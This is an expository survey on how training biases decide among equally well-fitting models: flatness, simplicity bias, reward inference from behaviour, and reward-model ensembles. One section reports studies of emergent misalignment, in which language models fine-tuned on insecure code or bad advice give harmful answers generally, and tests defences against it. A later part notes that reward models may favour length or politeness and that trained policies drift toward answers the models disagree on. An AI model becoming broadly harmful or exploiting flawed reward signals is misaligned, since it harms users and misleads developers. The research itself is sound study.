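The best evidence for flatness in language models comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022). They trained models to fill in missing words, and the loss was lower when a model gave the right word more probability. They generated the training text from a random grammar and two other artificial sources, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Models that reach this minimum all give the same, correct probabilities for the missing word.

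They then compared what the models had learned about the grammar by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on its activations to recover the hidden grammatical symbols behind a sentence. One model was trained normally. Another was trained adversarially, with an added objective meant to worsen performance on later tasks without raising the loss. The third was a hypothetical lookup table whose activations are the correct word probabilities.

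| Model | Pretraining loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a network or reads its activations uses its internals, which can differ between networks with the same outputs.

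Flatter models, which have a smaller trace, were more accurate. On a third task, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 55.7% and a trace of 8.0, compared with 50.2% and 19.3 for the adversarial one. When Liu and colleagues kept training two models after the loss had levelled off, the trace fell in both, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points in one and 4.0 in the other. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

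Liu and colleagues explain this by gradient noise. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text. Even a perfect model cannot predict every missing word with certainty, so each batch still moves the weights a little, although these gradients average out to zero. At the minimum, their covariance equals the Hessian of the loss, so the weights fluctuate most in the directions where the loss curves most. If many weight settings share the minimum loss, they form something like the floor of a valley, and the noise gradually moves the network towards the part where the walls are least steep. They prove that, for very small learning rates, SGD moves along the floor in the direction that reduces the trace of the Hessian fastest. This takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

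The proof does not fully cover the experiments, which used a variant of Adam with weight decay. In the experiments, flatness always changed along with training time, model size or a deliberately harmful objective, any of which could have affected accuracy independently of flatness. The later tasks in the grammar experiments used sentences from the same source as the training text, so the results provide little evidence about distribution shift.

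Liu and colleagues prove one result about a distribution shift. A one-layer transformer fills in missing brackets in strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this perfectly by counting brackets or by combining many random features of the string, and the counting solution is the flattest. Refitting that solution's output layer to $n$ random strings, most of them unbalanced, makes it give the exact difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets on every such string with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 99.9% for ten strings. This is encouraging, but the flattest solution follows the right rule here because of the particular task and network. In the earlier experiments with parentheses, weight decay favoured different rules depending on the number of layers.

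### Flatness and unfamiliar images

Larger comparisons give much less support to flatness. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in image networks and in BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the previous section. Overall, sharpness correlated poorly with error on new data. For 56 transformers trained on the ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on images from shifted sources. In several experiments, the correlation was consistently negative on the shifted data, meaning that sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

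Sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate $\eta$, which fits the limit of $2/\eta$ on curvature. High learning rates went with better results in some experiments and worse results in others, and the apparent value of flatness varied too. Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model where the property that determines error on new data is known. Different definitions of sharpness gave opposite trends, and the right definition depended on the data.

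These findings do not contradict the language-model experiments, because the image transformers differed in several training settings and were not tied on test error, and the studies used different sharpness measures. But the findings remove the main reason for using flatness to choose a model for unfamiliar inputs. A developer would first have to test whether flatter networks do better or worse under the shift expected for the task, and flatness was meant to replace that kind of test.

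### Simple functions and simple cues

Chris Mingard and colleagues have given the main evidence that neural networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions. They measured the share of random weight settings that produce each function. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a full list of outputs. Yet networks with random weights compute functions with short descriptions far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues also found that training returned each function roughly as often as random sampling would, among weight settings that fit the training data. On this account, training returns simple functions largely because so many weight settings produce them, and the optimiser has a smaller effect.

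If that is right, it helps explain why networks with millions of spare weights predict held-out data well, but it doesn't help much in choosing among networks that already do. The 100 trained copies of BERT all had whatever preference for simplicity BERT has, yet they differed widely in how they handled word order.

A preference for simple functions can also select the wrong cue. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In one data set, a single cut on one feature separates the classes. On each of the other 49 features, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four cuts.

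To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from other, randomly chosen examples. When they scrambled the simplest feature, the network's performance fell to chance. When they scrambled the other 49 together, performance did not change, so the network had not used them, even though each was a perfect predictor. Networks trained on pictures that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck also relied only on the simplest feature, the digit, so they would give a 0 above a truck the label for cars.

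In these examples, simplicity determined which of the equally accurate classifiers the network learned, and researchers could predict the result before training. But simplicity gives no reason to trust the network. A developer who wanted a vehicle detector would get a digit detector with perfect held-out accuracy. In another version of the data, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simplest feature, so that a classifier using it alone could be at most 95% accurate, while one using any of the other features could still reach 100%. The networks continued to rely on the noisy feature. A held-out test could detect that loss of accuracy, but when all the features are perfectly predictive, it can't detect which one the network relies on.

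*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have used artificial data sets like these, in which the features are easy to separate, because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can count the cuts needed for "word overlap" or "medical topic" in the same way. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut, even in balanced data, simply because some groups of examples are harder for the network than others.

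### Narrow and general harm

In fine-tuned language models, the simpler solution can be the more dangerous one. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced it more reliably with data sets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. A model can fit bad medical advice in at least two ways, by becoming harmful only on medical questions or by becoming harmful in general, and testing on held-out medical questions cannot distinguish the two.

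Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined why training returns the general solution. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) summarise the finding in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the general solution is more stable and requires a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm. A weight change of a given size can therefore lower the loss further by making the model harmful in general than by making it harmful only on medicine. To force the narrow solution, Soligo, Turner and colleagues penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved. The harm spread again after only a little further training without the penalty.

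If this holds, a developer who chose between the two models by norm or stability would pick the one that is harmful everywhere. The general solution may be simple partly because the original model already represents something like "harmful answer". Training then needs only a small adjustment to make such answers common, whereas the narrow solution also has to distinguish medical questions from others. Simplicity here depends on what the network learned earlier, much as the simplicity of "grue" depends on the language used to express it.

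Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent the general harm. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on four harmful data sets. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 24 unrelated questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. "Selected data" means they mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does.

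| Training domain | Unrelated: no safeguard | Unrelated: KL penalty | Unrelated: selected data | In domain: no safeguard | In domain: KL penalty | In domain: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

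The KL penalty nearly removed the general harm, but models trained with it also learned less of the training task, because the penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, wanted or not. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on algebra in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings, it solved 30% to 38% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty.

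The models trained with selected data are the better example of a tie. In their own domain they gave harmful answers about as often as the models with no safeguard, but they gave far fewer on unrelated questions. So the narrow solution exists and performs about as well in its domain as the general one. Training selected it because the data included a few hundred examples from outside the domain, which the general solution fits badly. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little.

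Changing the optimiser's settings did not have this effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on risky financial advice using many different learning-rate schedules. They searched for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but was clearly less harmful elsewhere. The largest such gap in harm was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more, so the large gap was probably chance. Training loss remained a good guide to general harm. This fits the claim that the general solution is much easier to reach, although the experiment used only one data set. The result also shows that an optimiser's implicit prior can matter a lot in one problem and hardly at all in another.

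Small features of the data matter more than a simple contrast between two solutions suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to lose their general harm after only a few good examples. Most of this effect was due to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models harmful and then harmless again.

### Predicting where the harm spreads

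Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use similarity instead of simplicity to predict how harmful behavior spreads. Before harmful fine-tuning, they ran the model on the training prompts and 822 other prompts, and measured the distance from each of the other prompts' activations to the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

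The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the scatter. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many layers gave similar results. In three of the four data sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Distance also predicted harm poorly for small changes in wording. Adding random characters to a prompt could change the harm a great deal, but the correlation with distance was only about −0.1.

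Li and colleagues also dispute that different data sets lead to the same general solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share a direction in their activations, and that removing it reduces the harm. Li and colleagues found a similar overlap between medical and financial advice, whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was about 0. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3%. A comparison of norm and stability on one data set may therefore not hold for another.

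Distance could help developers decide which prompts to test first. It cannot distinguish the narrow solution from the general one, because it depends only on the original model and the prompts, which are the same for both. It would give nearly identical predictions for Kaczér and colleagues' two medical models, although one gave harmful answers to 19.8% of unrelated questions and the other to 1.5%.

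Of the simplicity measures, only Shah and colleagues' count of cuts has predicted before training what networks do when cues that agreed in training disagree, and it did so on artificial data where the networks often used the wrong cue. Flatness correlated with accuracy on new tasks from a familiar source, but its correlation with accuracy under distribution shift has been weak or reversed, except in one toy case where the relation can be proved. None of these experiments tested whether compressed size, the local learning coefficient or the share of random weights predicts behaviour under a shift. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared norm and stability only after they had found both a narrow and a general solution and distinguished them by their answers to questions outside medicine.

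## Reward functions inferred from human behaviour

Most of the models compared so far give different outputs on some input, so a well-chosen test could separate them. Explanations of human behaviour can be harder to separate, because two of them can predict the same action in every possible situation and still attribute opposite wishes to the person.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, observers have the policy, or samples of it, and search for the reward function behind it. If they only want a machine to imitate a person, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function is the person's own, but it matters a great deal if the machine is supposed to pursue the person's goals better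 than the person does, or in new surroundings.

An environment consists of states $s$, actions $a$, and the probabilities that taking $a$ in $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each such step. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these rewards, with the reward after $t$ steps multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

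### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose Anna walks to a café and orders tea, and observers assume that she always takes the best action by her own reward function. A reward of zero for everything fits her behaviour perfectly, because it makes every action equally good. Her actual rewards multiplied by ten would also fit, but that ambiguity is harmless because the best actions stay the same.

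Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

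For example, suppose Anna's reward is $-0.6$ for the walk, 1 for tea and 0 for staying at home, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going out is worth $-0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.3$, so she goes. If the café has a potential of 1 and all other states have 0, the reward for the walk becomes $-0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3$ and the reward for the tea becomes $1 - 1 = 0$. Going out is still worth 0.3, but now Anna seems to enjoy the walk and not care about the tea. The difference matters if an assistant plans for her with a discount of 0.5, because going out is then worth $-0.1$ under the first reward function, so she should stay at home, but still 0.3 under the second.

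Two reward functions can also predict the same behaviour while assigning different rewards to the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose the café mistakenly serves coffee for 10% of tea orders. If tea is worth 1 and the mistaken coffee 0, ordering tea is worth 0.9 on average. It is also worth 0.9 if tea is worth −999 and the mistaken coffee 9,000, so Anna would behave the same way. If the café's error rate falls to 9%, ordering tea is worth 0.91 under the first reward function and about −99 under the second.

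Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank every policy identically exactly when the only differences between them are rescaling, shaping, and moving reward between outcomes without changing the average. If observers know only which policies are best, even more reward functions fit.

Observing a person in more environments can rule out more reward functions. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if observers could watch an optimal person in every possible environment, only the scale of the rewards and an added constant would remain unknown. A café with a 9% error rate would rule out the rewards of −999 and 9,000, because Anna would stop ordering tea there. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that for every true reward function,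 another one explains the same behaviour in a single environment but is as different from it as possible once the transition probabilities or the discount change even slightly.

### How early methods broke the tie

Ng and Russell, who first posed the problem formally in 2000, chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Doubling all rewards doubles the margin, so they also limited the size of the rewards and added a penalty on large ones. For a single choice of tea over coffee, with rewards $r_T$ and $r_C$ between −1 and 1, a simple version of the method maximises

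$$(r_T - r_C) - \lambda\,(|r_T| + |r_C|).$$

The method infers $r_T = 1$ and $r_C = -1$ if the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is below 1, and sets both rewards to 0 if $\lambda$ is above 1. In this example, it infers either the strongest preference allowed or none at all, depending on $\lambda$ rather than on anything Anna did. Using the margin to rule out the zero reward means assuming that people act optimally and have strong preferences.

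Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced optimal behaviour with noisy behaviour in 2008. Their maximum-entropy method looks for the most random pattern of behaviour that matches certain averages in the data, such as how often Anna drinks tea. In the resulting model, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Anna chooses tea 73% of the time, then

$$r_T - r_C = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

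Under this assumption, the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. The choices reveal only the difference between the two rewards, since adding 5 to both would predict the same choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for preferences between answers. In general, no single reward function fits such data best unless someone fixes the reward of one reference action.

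Bayesian methods, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, start from a prior over reward functions and typically use a similar noise model to compute how probable the observed behaviour is under each function. When two reward functions make the behaviour equally probable, any preference between them comes from the prior.

If people are noisily rational, the remaining ambiguity is mild. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard noisy models determine the reward function up to shaping and the movement of reward between outcomes, so the inferred function ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. But people's errors are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates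 the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An algorithm that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant relying on that inference might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

A good fit to a person's behaviour does not show that the inferred reward function is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly what the maximum-entropy model predicts for some reward function. The paper's method adds a normalisation rule that selects a single reward function, but if the person is not noisily rational in the way the model assumes, that function may not be the person's own.

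### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what observers can infer if they do not assume any particular kind of rationality. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which maps reward functions to policies and so contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

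The observers are assumed to know $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen, so further observation cannot help. Watching the person in other environments would resolve most of the ambiguity if the person acted optimally, but it does not help here. Asking the person does not help either, because the answer is also behaviour that every compatible pair must predict.

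"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose Anna chooses tea over coffee at home, but at work drinks the coffee a colleague has already poured for her. All five pairs in the table predict both choices exactly. The last two columns give the drink an assistant would serve if it maximised the reward in that row.

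| Planner | Reward | Served at home | Served at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better drink, unless one is already poured | 1 for tea, 0 for coffee | tea | tea |
| Takes the worse drink, unless one is already poured | −1 for tea, 0 for coffee | coffee | coffee |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and does what Anna does | 0 for everything | either | either |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Anna does, 0 otherwise | tea | coffee |
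| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Anna does, 0 otherwise | coffee | tea |

Most people would conclude, as in the top row, that Anna prefers tea and goes along with the coffee at work. Armstrong and Mindermann call the bottom three pairs degenerate. Under the indifferent planner Anna wants nothing, under the greedy planner she never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy planner every choice she makes is a mistake. Together the rewards in the table support every possible combination of drinks.

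These pairs predict identical behaviour, but the choice between them matters because the assistant keeps only the reward. It then pursues that reward with its own planner, which is different and perhaps much more capable.

Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the assistant could follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. At work, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant serves a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. Choosing by coin toss limits the assistant's expected regret to 1, and no other rule has a better guarantee. The bound covers the worst case and does not account for how plausible each reward function is, so a prior could still reduce regret on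 average.

The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an assistant could show Anna advertisements that make her order coffee everywhere. If observers assume she is always rational, they will conclude from her new behaviour that she wants coffee in those circumstances. If they assume advertisements can override her judgement, they will see the same behaviour as a mistake that the assistant caused.

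### Why a preference for short descriptions does not help

A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Any compatible pair yields the policy, because a short instruction can apply the planner to the reward. The policy in turn yields all three degenerate pairs through other short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "give 1 if the action matches this policy, and take the action with the highest reward". If $c$ is an upper limit on the combined length of these instructions, then for every compatible pair $(p,R)$

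$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. A similar argument applies to the second row of the table. Negating both the planner and the reward gives the pair $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they add only a few bits to the description. But an assistant that maximises $-R$ will bring about whatever Anna likes least.

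These results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the program for the sensible pair is a single "0", while all other pairs take enormous programs. They restrict their proof to languages in which the short instructions really are short, and consider it an open question what makes a language reasonable. Choosing a different language would help observers little, because they would already need to know Anna's true preferences to design a language that favours them.

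Another possible way to rule out the degenerate pairs is to count running time as well as program length. The greedy planner looks slow because it has to compute Anna's policy once for each available action to find out which one earns 1. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, one that adds running time to program length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, which computes the policy only once. To make the other two pairs fast as well, they let the planner read the reward function's source code, recognise its special form, and run the policy directly. This is contrived and they only sketch the proof, but a single fast degenerate pair is enough for their argument.

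Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet this requirement, if the proportions are chosen to balance the complexity of the planner and reward.

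### The unproved step

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with the sensible pair. The inequality shows only that a degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the sensible one. Under the common prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit, the sensible pair would be about a million times more probable if it were 20 bits shorter. It could be that much shorter if the shortest program for Anna's behaviour itself combined a preference for tea with a habit of accepting poured drinks. The degenerate pairs would then contain the same program plus an extra instruction.

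Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that sensible pairs are much longer than the shortest compatible ones, and they give three informal arguments. One is that human biases are intricate. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, influence how much people will pay for goods, and apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This shows that a sensible pair is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest compatible pair, which must also reproduce these effects because the policy contains them.

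Their second argument is better because it concerns information that the policy does not contain. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division into planner and reward therefore carries information about whoever made it. But this information could be small. If a short program could list 1,000 defensible divisions, choosing one would take only 10 bits.

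The third argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one. That is some evidence that none exists, though they were not searching for short programs.

If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might select the sensible pair in some languages. But that pair would be at most $c$ bits simpler than the degenerate pairs, and at most a few bits simpler than its own negative. Switching to another reasonable language could reverse either ordering, so simplicity would be a weak basis for deciding whether Anna loves or hates tea.

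### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot establish these assumptions, but they make it possible to infer wishes from behaviour. Assuming that people usually prefer what they choose when nobody has prepared anything for them would be enough to select the top row of the table.

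One such assumption concerns the process that produces the behaviour. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win his money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are opposites. If observers could read the algorithm in her head, they could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They would need to know what each part of the algorithm represents, which is much harder to determine for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

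Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data using such assumptions. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because someone who always minimises $-R$ also plans consistently, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that observers know the person's rewards in some tasks. For example, if observers know that Anna dislikes burnt toast but eats it when someone serves it, they can learn that she accepts whatever is in front of her and allow for this when they see her drinking coffee at work.

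The demonstrators were simulated people with known biases, such as impatience or overconfidence, who moved around a grid of rewards and hazards. When the rewards in some tasks were known, the researchers trained a neural network on those tasks to imitate the demonstrator's planning. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards in the remaining tasks until its plans matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

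Learning the planner could give better estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But compared with an exact planner whose assumptions were slightly wrong, the neural planner's inaccuracy worsened the estimates far more than learning improved them. Better neural planners might reduce this loss, but the method would still require knowing some of the rewards in advance or assuming that biases carry over between tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

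A person's biases can even help an observer infer rewards, if the observer knows what the biases are. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards beyond it are. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the hole, and so reveals which one is larger.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

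Any practical method has to assume a planner, which is a model of how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour, and no such model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from each standard planner before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. Assuming optimal behaviour leaves no room for departure, while assuming Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, leaves much more. Under Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward function still has the right best policies as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. Someone who usually accepts coffee at work when declining would be better for her fails this condition. The inferred reward function ranks all policies correctly only if the person is exactly Boltzmann rational, even if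 the assumed amount of noise in her choices is wrong.

None of the standard planners is robust to errors in the discount or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that keeping such an error small does not guarantee a similar reward function, although they had expected in 2022 that it would lead to one. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 is the largest possible difference, no error in the discount is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to nearly unrelated reward functions. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

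These are worst-case results, and they can involve reward functions as odd as the one that gives Anna −999 for tea and 9,000 for a mistaken coffee. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never return that function, but Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm's inductive bias cannot by itself guarantee a correct ranking of policies when the data are ambiguous. If two different reward functions produce the same behaviour, the algorithm receives the same data and returns the same answer for both, and that answer cannot be right in both cases. An answer midway between the two can at best halve the largest error.

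The guarantee improves only if the true reward function is also restricted. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a person's reward function is sparse, meaning that only a few things matter to them. Suppose also that the algorithm returns a sparse function whenever one fits, and that no two sparse functions that fit the same behaviour differ in an important way. Then the algorithm's answer is right with a probability of at least 95%. A preference for small or sparse rewards is therefore as reliable as the claim that people's rewards are small or sparse, and behaviour alone cannot establish that claim.

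## Reward models trained on the same human preferences

To learn what people want, developers of language models usually show them two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Many reward models fit the same choices equally well. The differences between them matter because developers then use the reward model to find high-scoring answers, either by best-of-n selection or by training a policy.

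### Fitting scores to comparisons

Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y^+$ that a person preferred, and the rejected answer $y^-$. A reward model $r$ gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores into a probability:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

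Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Observers who assumed Anna was noisily rational used the same formula to link her choices of tea and coffee to her rewards. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Developers usually start from an existing language model, called the base model, and give it a new final layer that outputs a score.

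As with Anna's drinks, the fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt $x$ doesn't change it. The constant doesn't matter when one reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, but it causes problems when developers combine several models. For example, if they take the lowest of the models' scores for each answer, a model with a very low constant will always determine the result.

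Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove the freedom with a small penalty. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

with $\eta = 0.01$. The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, so scores of 3 and 2 become 0.5 and −0.5. If each prompt has only one pair, this selects one of many equivalent models without changing how any of them ranks the answers.

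Such a penalty cannot remove a second ambiguity, which is why people preferred one answer to another. A preferred answer may be more accurate, longer and more polite than the rejected one, and the label is the same whichever quality led the person to choose it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a reward model may therefore learn to favour length or politeness. Two reward models that rely on different qualities can fit the same comparisons and still rank new answers differently.

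### Twenty-five models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much such models differ. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

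One task was to summarise Reddit posts. At the largest size, with 3 billion weights, the 25 models agreed with the human choice on 71.4% of held-out pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On answers from a chat assistant, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used the models for best-of-n selection. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same summary.

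| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

When choosing among 16 summaries, reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, even though all the models were later trained on the same human preferences. The pretraining seed had a similar effect on the BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

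Different choices would be harmless if the chosen summaries were equally good, which can be checked by having the other models score each choice. A randomly drawn summary averaged 0.67. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 when scored by the model that chose it, 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. The improvement over a random summary was therefore only about three quarters as large when measured by models with different pretraining seeds. The fraction was about the same when choosing between only two summaries, so in this test more selection increased the real and illusory gains in about the same proportion.

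Training a policy on the scores can move its answers much further from the original policy's than best-of-n does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy. As training went on, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policies' answers, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The models had agreed fairly well on answers like those in the preference data, but training led the policies to produce answers unlike them.

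### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging the scores of a group of them, called an ensemble, should make it harder for a bad answer to win because one model overrates it. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and used a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the same policy.

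| Reward model used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge had been trained on the same preferences as the models it judged, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single models, although the difference between the two kinds was not significant on the assistant's answers.

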